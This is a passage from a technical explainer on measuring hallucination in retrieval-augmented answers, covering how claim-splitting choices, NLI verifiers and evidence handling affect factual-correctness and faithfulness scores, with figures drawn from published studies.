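They tested this on 726 claims from model-written biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and, for a supported claim, rested on the right person's page:

| How the claims were written | All claims | Claims that people had labelled unsupported |
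|---|---|---|
| Split with no added context | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 38.8% |
| A simple instruction to add context | 76.2% | 33.6% |

The right-hand column matters most for detecting hallucination. Without added context, the verifier accepted more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, and with molecular facts it still accepted about 61%. These biographies are an extreme case, but retrieved passages about two versions of a product, or two patients, could cause the same confusion.

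Adding context can also make a correct claim fail. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, a splitter expanded the claim "The album was released in 2018" to name the album and call it a compilation. An article that confirms the date but doesn't mention a compilation doesn't support the expanded claim, so a correct date counts as an error. In an experiment with 812 claims and evidence written for the purpose, unnecessary additions caused this problem in 1.7% of claims with one prompt and 9.6% with another. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, describe a tension between splitting, which isolates a fact, and adding context, which puts other facts back in.

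### How finely to split, and how much to keep

Ragas has two settings for splitting text into claims, and each can be low or high. Atomicity controls how finely the splitter divides a sentence, and coverage controls how much of the sentence's information the claims include.

The Ragas documentation illustrates atomicity with a sentence about Albert Einstein. The low setting keeps the sentence whole, while the high setting splits it into three claims: that he was a German theoretical physicist, that he developed the theory of relativity, and that he contributed to quantum mechanics. The first claim still combines a nationality and a profession, although the documentation describes highly atomic claims as indivisible. A response that called Einstein an Austrian physicist would therefore lose credit for both.

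Splitting a claim into smaller claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson divide a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags into one claim per state, then show that the splitting could continue to "California has implemented a ban" and finally "California exists". For this reason, they leave atomicity out of their evaluation. In practice, splitters stop at different points. One comparison that Gunjal and Durrett cite found an average of 20.2 claims per biography with one method and 32.9 with another. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those.

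#### How low coverage can hide an error

Ragas illustrates coverage with a sentence that calls Marie Curie a Polish and naturalized-French physicist and chemist and mentions her pioneering research on radioactivity. With high coverage, it lists four claims that together keep both nationalities, both professions and the word "pioneering". With low coverage, it lists two: "Marie Curie was a physicist" and "Marie Curie conducted research on radioactivity".

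Suppose a response had called her a Russian physicist. The low-coverage split would still produce "Marie Curie was a physicist". Any sensible reference supports that claim, so precision could be 1.0 even though the response gets her nationality wrong. The verifier can't catch this error because the split dropped her nationality before verification.

A splitter can also hide an error by making a statement vaguer. If it turns "Tours cost 8 euros" into "There is a charge for tours", the library reference supports the claim, and the claims no longer include the one statement in the response that contradicts the context.

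Both settings are low by default. The documentation recommends low atomicity and low coverage for uses such as summarization, where only the key information matters, and high settings for detailed analysis. Detecting hallucination therefore requires high coverage, but an existing score may have been computed with low coverage. Low coverage can also leave a required fact out of the reference's list of claims, in which case a response that omits the fact loses no recall.

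The settings guide a language model, which may not follow them exactly. In the documentation's example of low atomicity and low coverage, a sentence calling Charles Babbage an English mathematician, philosopher, inventor and mechanical engineer becomes two claims, one about him as a mathematician and one about him as an inventor. A splitter following the Einstein example would have written a single claim. Setting coverage to high makes omissions less likely, but someone still has to check the lists of claims for them.

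Low atomicity is less harmful than low coverage in this respect, because the verifier can still reject a long claim that combines a true statement with a false one. High coverage can lower precision when the reference is as narrow as those for the nuclear plant, because every extra detail it keeps becomes another claim to check against that reference.

### Checking that nothing was added or lost

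A splitter can go wrong in several ways, some of which can't be seen from the score alone. The Sydney and growth-rate examples below come from *FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and the fighter aircraft example comes from *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024). The others are invented.

| Failure | Original text | Claim on the list | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost negation | The library does not charge for entry. | The library charges for entry. | A correct statement counts as an error. |
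| Lost condition | Sales will reach 30 million if growth in 2024 matches 2023. | Growth in 2024 matches 2023. | The response has to answer for something it didn't assert. |
| Merged facts | It was closed from 2018 to 2021 for repairs. | The same sentence, unsplit | One verdict covers two facts, so both pass or both fail. |
| Duplicate | Entry is free. | "Entry is free" and "Visitors pay nothing to enter" | One fact counts twice. |
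| Invented claim | Sydney, the capital of Australia, has an opera house. | Sydney is the capital of New South Wales. | The splitter replaces an error with a true statement. |
| Lost subject | The success of the Su-57 will depend partly on how it performs in combat. | One factor is its performance in combat situations. | The verifier has to guess what the claim is about. |
| True but misleading | Visitors praised the tours until the price went up. | Visitors praised the tours. | The claim passes, though the sentence implied that the praise had stopped. |

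The Sydney case is a particular risk when the splitter is a capable language model, because the model may have learned the right answer and write that instead. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes the same failure with an actor's date of birth. If the splitter corrects the date, the response gets credit for a fact it got wrong.

The misleading claim is the hardest to catch, because the original sentence entails it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that a split can preserve what a text states but lose what a reader will infer from it. The survey found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting preserves even the truth of a claim, so the remaining option is to measure how well a given splitter does.

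#### Three measures from DecMetrics

Huang scores a split with three NLI-based formulas, where *c* is the original text, *ac* is the list of claims, and *n* is the number of claims.

Completeness is the probability, according to an NLI model, that the claims taken together support the original text:

completeness = P(supported | *c*, *ac*)

Correctness is the share of claims that the original text supports:

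correctness = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[NLI(*c*, *ac*ᵢ) = supported]

The bracket counts as 1 if the original supports claim number *i* and as 0 otherwise.

Semantic entropy measures how varied the claims are. A program puts two claims in the same cluster if either one entails the other, and P(*C*) is the share of claims in cluster *C*:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(*C*) × log P(*C*)

In the library response, none of the four claims entails another, so there are four clusters, each with a share of 1/4. The entropy is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. If the splitter adds a fifth claim, "It was closed", the claims about the dates and the repairs both entail it, so those three form one cluster. The shares are then 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and the entropy falls to 0.95. A response left as a single claim has an entropy of 0.

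Entropy improves on an older measure, DecompScore, from *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024). DecompScore counts the claims that the original text supports, so a splitter could raise it by writing the same fact several ways. But entropy is only useful alongside correctness and completeness. In Huang's tests, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, wrote many different claims, few of which came from the text. It had by far the highest entropy, 2.62, with a correctness of 10.8% and a completeness of 24.4%.

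Completeness is the most important measure for detecting hallucination. If "Tours cost 8 euros" becomes "There is a charge for tours", correctness stays at 100%, because the response entails the vaguer claim. Completeness should fall, because the price can't be recovered from the list of claims. It should also fall when the claim about the praised tours is split into "Visitors praised the tours" and "The price went up", because the split loses the connection expressed by "until".

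Huang also used the three measures as a reward for training small splitters. The largest, with 0.78 billion parameters, reached 93.7% completeness and 99.0% correctness, compared with 95.7% and 94.8% for Qwen3-32B, a general model about forty times its size. But the reward contributed little to these scores. A version trained only on example splits had nearly the same completeness and correctness, and only its entropy was lower, at 0.25 instead of 0.28. The texts were also easy to split, averaging about 1.5 claims each.

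#### Ratings of quality from FactLens

Mitra and colleagues rate a split as low, medium or high on six qualities. Atomicity, coverage and redundancy have roughly the meanings used so far. Sufficiency measures whether a claim can be understood alone, fabrication whether it contains something the original doesn't, and readability whether it is natural English. Some ratings come from a language model, and others from counting the subjects and objects in each claim.

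To check the automatic ratings, two people rated seven splits of each of ten texts. Most of the splits were deliberately flawed. The correlation between the automatic and human ratings was 0.61 for coverage, 0.58 for atomicity and 0.56 for redundancy, but only 0.34 for fabrication and 0.14 for sufficiency. So a program can detect a missing fact fairly well, but is close to useless at detecting a claim that has lost its context. People also found sufficiency difficult to judge, and agreed on it less than on any other quality.

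On 733 texts from an existing benchmark, Mitra and colleagues found little fabrication by GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, with averages of 1.02 and 1.01 on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high). However, fabrication had the greatest weight of the four qualities in their model for predicting a correct final verdict, so invented claims seem to be rare but damaging to the verdict.

#### How often splitters fail

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three published methods, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD. VeriScore extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable, SAFE builds on the FActScore prompt, and DnD is the method of Wanner and colleagues. All four used GPT-4o on the same Copilot answers. To measure coverage, the researchers had a language model list the pieces of information in each sentence, mark each piece as checkable or not, and determine whether the extracted claims included it.

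| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that the source supports | Checkable information kept | Uncheckable information left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims were almost perfectly accurate but left out 44% of the checkable information. DnD kept the most, but the source didn't support about one in nine of its claims. Claimify had the best balance, although its inventors also designed the test, and it still left out about an eighth of the checkable information. Even a perfect verifier would miss an error in that eighth.

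Removing Claimify's selection step lowered its overall coverage score from 83.7 to 54.4, and removing disambiguation lowered it to 75.9. The authors reviewed samples of the automatic judgements and agreed with 97% of the coverage labels. For the support column, they replaced a trained NLI classifier with a prompted language model. On 80 claims they had labelled themselves, the classifier's labels differed from theirs 32 times in one configuration and 12 in another, while the language model's differed five times.

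The results for *VetScore* (2026), a metric for long answers to veterinary questions, are more reassuring. Its developers read 120 randomly chosen splits and found problems in 11. Five claims had shifted slightly in meaning, three texts needed further splitting, two claims had an unresolved pronoun, and one claim was uninformative. They found no invented or missing claims. Correcting the faulty splits changed the scores of those texts by an average of 0.07, which could move a single answer across a threshold. The average change over all 120 was 0.006.

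A team can do the same with its own data in an afternoon by comparing a hundred responses with their claims and marking what is missing, added or changed. Hu and colleagues automated part of this work by having GPT-4o look for omissions, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changes of meaning, and rewrite the claims accordingly. For ChatGPT's answers, the verdicts' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts, so guessing gives 50%) rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's splitting prompt. It rose only from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore's prompt, which splits less finely.

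### When splitting makes the verdicts more accurate

Factual correctness is measured as a share of claims, so the text has to be split into claims first. This doesn't determine how fine the split should be, or whether verdicts on small claims are more reliable than a verdict on the whole text.

Splitting should help because a false detail can go unnoticed among true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a text with three assertions, one of which gets the direction of a change in brain cells wrong. A verifier that judges the text as a whole may accept it because the evidence strongly supports the other two assertions, but would reject the wrong one if it checked each separately. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same kind of error, with the verifier tending to accept a claim on partial evidence when the splitter had left several facts in it.

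In practice the results vary a great deal. Hu and colleagues compared verdicts on unsplit texts with verdicts on the same texts after splitting, using verifiers of different strength. These are some of their figures for balanced accuracy:

| Texts | Verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore's split | FActScore's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore, a weaker classifier | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
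| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck, a stronger classifier | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| Answers by ChatGPT | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| Answers by ChatGPT | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore's prompt splits the most finely, into about 3.9 claims for each Wikipedia text and 8.7 for each ChatGPT answer. It gave the best result with the weakest verifier and the worst with the others. The explanation that Hu and colleagues offer is a trade-off:

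gain = A(k_d) × (1 − E) − A(k_o) × (1 − e_r)

A(k) is the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k. The original text has complexity k_o, and the claims have a lower average complexity, k_d. The term e_r is the chance that one search for evidence goes wrong. E combines the splitting errors with the errors from all the separate searches.

Splitting can help a weak verifier and hurt a strong one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let E be 0.15 and e_r be 0.05. A weak verifier that judges 60% of whole texts and 80% of small claims correctly gains 0.11 from splitting (0.80 × 0.85 − 0.60 × 0.95). A strong verifier that judges 85% of whole texts and 90% of small claims correctly loses about 0.04 (0.90 × 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.95), because its accuracy is only slightly higher on small claims, which doesn't make up for the errors in splitting.

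The length of the text matters in a similar way. Hu and colleagues took texts of one to nine sentences and told GPT-4o to split each into a fixed number of claims. For one-sentence texts, F1 fell from 0.94 unsplit to 0.85 with nine claims. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 unsplit to 0.86 with three or four claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. The best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences. Mitra and colleagues also found that splitting helped more when a text contained more claims.

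These experiments differ from factual correctness in two ways. Hu and colleagues needed a separate search for each claim, whereas factual correctness uses an existing reference, so search errors affect neither side of the formula. Both groups also combined the verdicts into one for the whole text instead of counting them, as factual correctness does.

Removing the search is not enough to make splitting worthwhile. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the classifier of that name, tested splitting with the source documents supplied. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, and the results for trained classifiers were mixed, at two to four times the cost. Huang later repeated the test with a different splitter. The best classifier had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on unsplit texts, 73.3% with claims from GPT-4 and 72.4% with claims from Huang's own model. Huang attributes the decline to the rule for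 combining verdicts, under which a text passes only if every claim does. Wrongly rejecting one trivial claim then fails the whole text. In factual correctness, the same mistake lowers the score only by that claim's share.

Splitting a text into claims seems to work better when each claim is checked against evidence chosen for it. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.0625 on one dataset when each claim had its own evidence. When every claim came with the same evidence for the whole text, the change was negligible, and on another dataset poor-quality claims lowered F1 by 0.067. Factual correctness also uses the same evidence for every claim, since the verifier compares each one with the entire reference. This can hardly matter when the reference is three sentences long, but it may make faithfulness scores computed over long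 retrieved passages less accurate.

*Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking numerical claims into yes/no questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some questions were about side issues and led the model's reasoning away from the disputed figure. A splitter should keep a figure together with its unit, date and subject, and leave a claim such as "Tours cost 8 euros" whole.

For short, context-based answers, these considerations favour keeping every detail and separating two details only if one could be wrong while the other is right. The library response then has four claims in three sentences, because the reason for the closure could be wrong even if the closure itself is reported correctly.

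The closest test of splitting for this kind of task is *Rethinking Atomic Decomposition for LLM Judges*, which graded answers against references on three question-answering benchmarks, with 200 examples from each. It compared a language model prompted to split the answer and judge the claims with the same model prompted to judge the answer whole. The whole-answer judge did as well or better on two of the three benchmarks, mostly because it was better at noticing incomplete answers. Ragas may not share this weakness, because it uses separate prompts for splitting and judging and also splits the reference to find omissions, but the study did not test such multi-stage designs. A team that needs only a pass or fail for each answer has reason to try a whole-answer judge on the same data first.

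## Judging each claim by natural language inference

Once both texts are lists of claims, the verifier can judge each claim by natural language inference (NLI), with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) describes the probability of entailment as a measure of how well the evidence supports the claim.

Entailment depends on the order of the two texts. "Entry is free and tours cost 5 euros" entails "Entry is free", but not the reverse. Factual correctness finds unsupported additions by using the reference as the premise and the response's claims as hypotheses. It finds omissions by using the response as the premise and the reference's claims as hypotheses.

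Swapping the premise and hypothesis makes the score detect omissions instead of hallucinations. In *FActBench*, a benchmark for medical texts, Afzal, Vladika and Matthes (2025) write that they use the generated answer as the premise and the reference answer as the hypothesis, because a good answer should entail the reference. An answer that contained the whole reference plus five invented claims would pass this test. Elsewhere they say that entailment shows that the original text supports a fact, which requires the opposite order, so the first description may be a mistake.

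### How the verifier reaches a verdict

A trained classifier is a fairly small language model that outputs a number for each label instead of writing text. Developers train it on pairs that people have labelled, such as the photo captions from Bowman and colleagues or MNLI, a later collection covering more kinds of writing. DeBERTa is a popular choice. The version tested in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System* (Yang and Huang, 2026) has about 0.3 billion parameters.

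The classifier reads the premise and the hypothesis together and computes a raw score *z* for each label. A standard formula, softmax, turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(label) = exp(*z* of that label) / sum of exp(*z*) over all labels

Raw scores of 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program can turn these into a verdict by taking the most probable label, or by accepting the claim only if the probability of entailment is above a cut-off such as 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the claim passes under the first rule but fails under the second.

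Some classifiers give a single score for support instead of using the three labels. Vectara's HHEM works this way, with a recommended cut-off of 0.5, and its open version has only 0.06 billion parameters. MiniCheck also classifies each claim as either supported or unsupported, and its versions range from under one billion to seven billion parameters.

A prompted language model is given an instruction, the evidence and the claims, and writes its verdicts as text. The verdicts usually come without a probability, so there is no cut-off to adjust, but a program with access to the model's token probabilities can use the probability of the word "entailment". Cherif points out that a language model used as a judge can itself hallucinate.

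By default, Ragas judges claims by prompting a language model. Its factual correctness and faithfulness metrics both use a prompt named NLIStatementPrompt, which supplies one text and a list of statements. For each statement, the model must return the exact wording, a reason, and a verdict of 1 or 0. The prompt labels the text "context" in both metrics, although factual correctness puts the reference there, or the response when it checks for omissions.

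The prompt doesn't use the three NLI labels, despite its name. An early prompt in the Ragas format, which shahules786 (2023) posted on GitHub, has the heading "Natural language inference" but already restricts the model to "Yes" (1) or "No" (0).

Because the prompt takes a list, one call to the model can judge every claim in a response. This saves money, but the verdict on one claim may depend on the others in the list. Verdicts can also change when the same prompt runs again. The library includes a function that combines repeated verdicts by majority, so 0, 0 and 1 become 0. For faithfulness, users who prefer a classifier can use a variant in which a language model splits the answer into claims and HHEM judges them.

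### What becomes of neutral claims

These are the labels for the four claims in the library response, first with the reference as the premise and then with the context:

| Claim in the response | Against the reference | Against the context |
|---|---|---|
| It was closed from 2018 to 2021. | Entailed | Entailed |
| It was closed for repairs. | Neutral | Entailed |
| Entry is free. | Entailed | Entailed |
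| Tours cost 8 euros. | Contradicted | Contradicted |

If each claim is judged only as supported or unsupported, the reference supports two claims and the context supports three. The claim about repairs and the claim with the wrong price both score 0 against the reference.

Merging neutral with contradiction avoids some arguments about which label applies. A strict reader could call the price of 8 euros neutral, because the reference doesn't rule out a second tour at that price. With a two-way verdict, the claim fails whether it is neutral or a contradiction.

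The program could also merge neutral with entailment, so that a claim fails only if the evidence contradicts it. DeepEval, another open-source testing library, reportedly scores faithfulness this way. A high score then shows only that the verifier found no contradictions. For example, the response "There is a café. Dogs are welcome." to the library question would score 1.0 without a single supported claim, because the context mentions neither detail and so contradicts neither. When claims are checked against the reference, this rule would accept the true detail about repairs, but also "It was closed because of a fire".

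Keeping all three labels and reporting the share of claims with each one shows how much of a response contradicts the reference and how much the reference doesn't address. For the library response, the reference supports 50% of the claims, contradicts 25% and doesn't address 25%. The entailment probability alone is not enough to distinguish contradicted claims from unaddressed ones. Yang and Huang gave a classifier the premise "I am a dog". The entailment probability was 0.023 for "I am a cat", which contradicts the premise, and 0.022 for "You are a cat", which is about someone else.

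#### Three labels and a search for evidence

Asking for three labels may also improve two-way verdicts. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) prompts a language model to work through three steps in a single response. The model first splits the text into smaller claims. For each claim, it then looks for a passage in the source that supports or refutes it, and labels the claim entailed, contradicted or, if it finds no such passage, neutral. Finally, it accepts the text only if every claim is entailed.

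The researchers added the instructions one at a time to find out which helped, and averaged the accuracy of eight models on 100 examples from each of three datasets. ClaimVerify contains factual claims with sources, LFQA contains long answers with retrieved passages, and TofuEval contains summaries.

| Instructions | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the text, with no method given | 71.0% | 82.6% | 68.8% | 74.1% |
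| Split it, then use two labels | 71.1% | 80.5% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Split it, then use three labels | 73.1% | 79.5% | 72.3% | 75.0% |
| Also find the evidence for each claim | 74.5% | 83.1% | 71.6% | 76.4% |

Splitting answers into claims didn't help by itself. Splitting them and using three labels instead of two raised the average by 1.7 points, though accuracy on LFQA fell. Eliav and colleagues suggest that having to distinguish neutral from contradiction makes the model examine the source more closely. With samples this small, differences of a point or two on one dataset could be due to chance.

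In the full experiment, the instructions raised the accuracy of four reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, by an average of 3.76 points. Four ordinary models gained about half as much on average, and all four did worse on the summaries. QwQ-32B-Preview had the largest average gain, 5.7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest of the reasoning models, 1.0 point.

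Two of the researchers also read the reasoning of two models on 40 examples. When given no method, DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified the relevant evidence, or its absence, for 72% of claims. With the instructions, this rose to 97%, and the share of claims it labelled correctly rose from 85% to 90%. Neither model made a mistake in combining the labels, so the remaining errors came from earlier steps.

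The Ragas prompt requires a reason but not a passage from the evidence. A team could change the prompt so that the model quotes the supporting words before giving its verdict, which would also make the verdicts easier for people to check. The extra text would increase token use. CLATTER, for example, uses considerably more tokens than a plain question.

### Choosing between a classifier and a prompted model

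Trained classifiers used to be cheaper to run than large language models but less accurate. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that weakens this trade-off. The verifier, also called FaithLens, is a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained to judge whether or not a claim is hallucinated and to explain its verdict. It treats a claim as hallucinated if the claim contradicts the document, misinterprets it, or can't be verified from it, so neutral claims count as hallucinated.

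To make the training examples, Si and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2, a large reasoning model, judge claims from public datasets and explain its verdicts. They discarded an example if the verdict was wrong, if the explanation did not make the small model more confident in the right label, or if the example failed to help on at least half of a varied set of other cases. They kept about 28,000 of 52,000 examples.

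After training on these, FaithLens went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for a correct verdict, the right format, and an explanation that led an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B to the correct verdict. The last reward is a clever way to score explanations without human graders, but it measures whether an explanation leads a model to the right answer, not whether it describes how FaithLens reached that answer.

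They tested it on 12 datasets, using macro-F1. This is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding supported claims and one for finding unsupported claims, so a verifier can't do well by giving everything the more common label. They also recorded the cost of judging 1,200 claims. Converted to 1,000 claims, the results are:

| Verifier | Macro-F1 | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | about $0.08 |
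| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $9.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.6 | $12.08 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $7.33 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 80.7 | not given |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 76.8 | $0.67 |
| o1 | 76.8 | $117.17 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $6.08 |

Price is a poor guide to accuracy here. The most expensive model, o1, tied in accuracy with the cheapest general model. Letting DeepSeek-V3.2 reason before answering added 7.6 points for a third of a dollar per 1,000 claims. The FaithLens cost assumes a processor rented at $0.80 an hour and in constant use, so a team that checks a few hundred claims a week would pay more per claim. Newer general models have replaced those in the table and may have closed the gap in accuracy.

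The models also differ in speed. On a consumer graphics card, Yang and Huang measured 25 milliseconds per check for HHEM, 38 for DeBERTa and 165 for a version of MiniCheck with about a billion parameters. GPT-4o took 520 milliseconds over the internet. These delays matter when a system checks each answer before showing it to a user, but hardly matter for a test that runs overnight.

Published accuracy figures vary so much between studies that they are a poor basis for choosing a verifier. Eliav and colleagues report that MiniCheck has an accuracy of 60.2% on ClaimVerify and 55.6% on LFQA, while Si and colleagues report macro-F1 scores of 85.6 and 89.0 on datasets with the same names. Si and colleagues used a version of the datasets with corrected labels, and the two groups may also have used different examples and different versions of MiniCheck. The difference between accuracy and macro-F1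 is unlikely to explain gaps of 25 points or more on its own.

### Evidence longer than the verifier can read

Many classifiers accept only 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. Retrieved passages often exceed this limit, but a three-sentence reference fits into any verifier. Length is therefore mainly a problem when checking faithfulness to retrieved passages.

Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Context*, describe a solution from Deepchecks, a company that evaluates AI applications. It applies the idea of RAG a second time, retrieving evidence for each claim:

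1. Split the answer into pieces of at most 60 tokens, and remove pieces that state no fact, such as greetings.
2. Split the context into chunks.
3. For each claim, retrieve the most relevant chunks, choosing the number so that they fit into the 512-token window with the claim.
4. Use an NLI model to compute the probability that each retrieved chunk entails the claim.
5. Combine the probabilities, giving more weight to low ones.

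Gerner and colleagues report an F1 of 0.83 for detecting answers with hallucinations in RAGTruth. The company's current product achieved that score, using its own unpublished NLI model and improved splitting and retrieval. The method described in the paper scored 0.72 with openly available models, and a team that builds it from the paper would probably score closer to that.

The design also adds a new source of error, because a supported claim looks unsupported if the retrieval step misses the right chunk. Gerner and colleagues acknowledge that the small window forces them to retrieve few chunks, which makes a miss more likely.

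#### Checking every part of the context

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim against every part of the context, without a retrieval step. It splits the context into overlapping windows of 25 sentences, and a prompted model labels the claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless for each window. If any window contradicts the claim, the provisional label is contradicted. If none does, but at least one supports the claim, the provisional label is entailed. The model then reads the whole context and gives a final label, using the provisional label only as a hint about where to look.

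With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, RT4CHART did far better than HHEM at finding answers with at least one unsupported claim. Yu and colleagues used two sets of RAGTruth answers with revised labels, RAGTruth++ with 408 answers and their own RAGTruth-Enhance with 2,675:

| Test set | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ | RT4CHART | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| RAGTruth++ | HHEM | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 |
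| RAGTruth-Enhance | RT4CHART | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | HHEM | 0.894 | 0.608 | 0.724 |

Precision here is the share of flagged answers that contained a hallucination, and recall is the share of answers with hallucinations that the method flagged. On RAGTruth++, HHEM raised no false alarms but missed almost three quarters of the answers with hallucinations.

HHEM was at a disadvantage because it judged each whole answer against the whole context, while RT4CHART judged single claims. GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 0.727 on RAGTruth++ when given the whole context and answer in one prompt and asked to mark the hallucinated parts. Most of RT4CHART's advantage over HHEM in judging whole answers therefore seems to come from the language model, and splitting the answer and the context added about 0.05 to F1. Splitting helped much more with locating the errors, raising F1 from 0.081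 to 0.404.

Window size also affects accuracy. On RAGTruth-Enhance, using windows of 15 sentences with an overlap of 10 lowered F1 from 0.840 to 0.743, mostly by causing false alarms. Smaller windows split up the evidence, and having more windows raises the chance that one will appear to contradict the claim.

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger open model, raised F1 to 0.887 on RAGTruth++ but lowered it to 0.795 on RAGTruth-Enhance, where GLM-4.7 flagged nearly every bad answer but also many good ones. Three identical runs with GPT-4o mini on RAGTruth++ averaged an F1 of 0.779, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The whole procedure cost $27.93 for RAGTruth-Enhance, or about one cent per answer.

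The revised labels also change how to interpret Deepchecks' score of 0.83. When other annotators relabelled the 408 answers in RAGTruth++, the number of marked hallucinations rose from 86 to 865. Under the original labels, a detector's precision falls when it flags a real error that was not marked. RAGTruth-Enhance may also be biased, because people reviewed only the answers where a language model's labels differed from the original ones. This could favour detectors built on language models, though in a check of 70 unreviewed answers, over 98% of the labels were correct.

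### Evidence spread over several passages

Dividing the context into parts can separate two facts that support a claim only together. Yang and Huang illustrate this with the claim that CityA is the capital of CountryA:

| Premise | Entailment probability |
|---|---|
| CityA is a capital city. | 0.030 |
| CityA is a city of CountryA. | 0.117 |
| Both sentences together | 0.632 |

A program that checks each passage separately and keeps the highest score would use 0.117 and reject the claim. The lower scores are correct, since neither sentence alone is enough to support the claim.

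Yang and Huang's solution is to group related passages before the classifier sees them. Their program splits the retrieved documents into chunks and represents each chunk as an embedding. It links chunks whose embeddings are closer than average, finds the links that lie on the most shortest paths between chunks, and merges the chunks at either end of those links until a group reaches 1,024 tokens. The classifier then judges the answer against each group. The final score is a weighted average:

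S = Σ *r*ₖ × *e*ₖ

Here *e*ₖ is the entailment probability for group *k*, and the weight *r*ₖ is the group's share of the total relevance, so the weights add up to 1. The answer passes if S is above 0.4. The weights keep irrelevant groups, which have low entailment probabilities, from making a supported answer fail.

They tested it on questions that require two documents. Each question came with either the right answer or a false one written by a language model, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On the hardest questions, where the false answers combined correct facts in the wrong way, grouping raised HHEM's accuracy from 52.5% to 82.4% and MiniCheck's from 78.3% to 85.0%. The accuracy of TrueTeacher, a classifier with 11 billion parameters, fell slightly, from 81.1% to 80.2%. Grouping seems to make up for a small model's difficulty with long inputs, so it helps a larger model less.

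The results were weaker on HaluEval, a broader collection of hallucinated answers, where the system reached 58.1%, compared with 79.4% for ChatGPT. Sentences on similar topics also aren't always logically connected, so a group may contain related sentences but lack the one that completes the argument.

A prompted model that accepts long inputs can read the entire context, as it does in the last step of RT4CHART. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, an answer says that verified new users can get a single seven-day extension of a free trial. One sentence of the policy limits the extension to the free trial, another limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third gives its length. No single window of the policy contains all three sentences, so the claim is provisionally labelled "baseless", and the model corrects the label after reading the full policy. This step raised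 F1 from 0.740 to 0.776 on RAGTruth++ but made no difference on RAGTruth-Enhance.

### Passages that contradict each other

When one retrieved passage supports a claim and another contradicts it, the verdict depends arbitrarily on which of the usual rules is applied. The claim passes if any support is enough, but fails if contradiction takes priority. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) instead weighs the evidence by probability.

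The method treats the claim and each passage as statements that may be true or false. The claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and each passage with 0.99, or less if its source is unreliable. A language model then labels the relation between each passage and the claim and gives the label a probability *p*. If the passage entails the claim, the combination in which the passage is true and the claim is false gets a weight of 1 − *p*, and every other combination gets *p*. If the passage contradicts the claim, the combination in which both are true gets 1 − *p*, and the others get *p*.

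In their example, one passage entails the claim with *p* = 0.8 and another contradicts it with *p* = 0.9. To find the weight for a true claim, the method adds up the cases in which each passage is true or false:

- First passage: 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8
- Second passage: 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108
- Product: 0.0864

The same steps for a false claim give 0.206 × 0.9 = 0.1854. The probability that the claim is true is therefore 0.0864 / (0.0864 + 0.1854), or 0.32, and the claim fails.

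Marinescu and colleagues then add a third passage that contradicts the second and has no bearing on the claim. This makes the second passage less credible. They report that the claim's probability rises to 0.59 and it passes. The size of the increase depends on the strength of the new contradiction. With a single weight table between the second and third passages, 0.59 requires a *p* of about 0.985. With a *p* of 0.9, the claim would reach only 0.41 and still fail.

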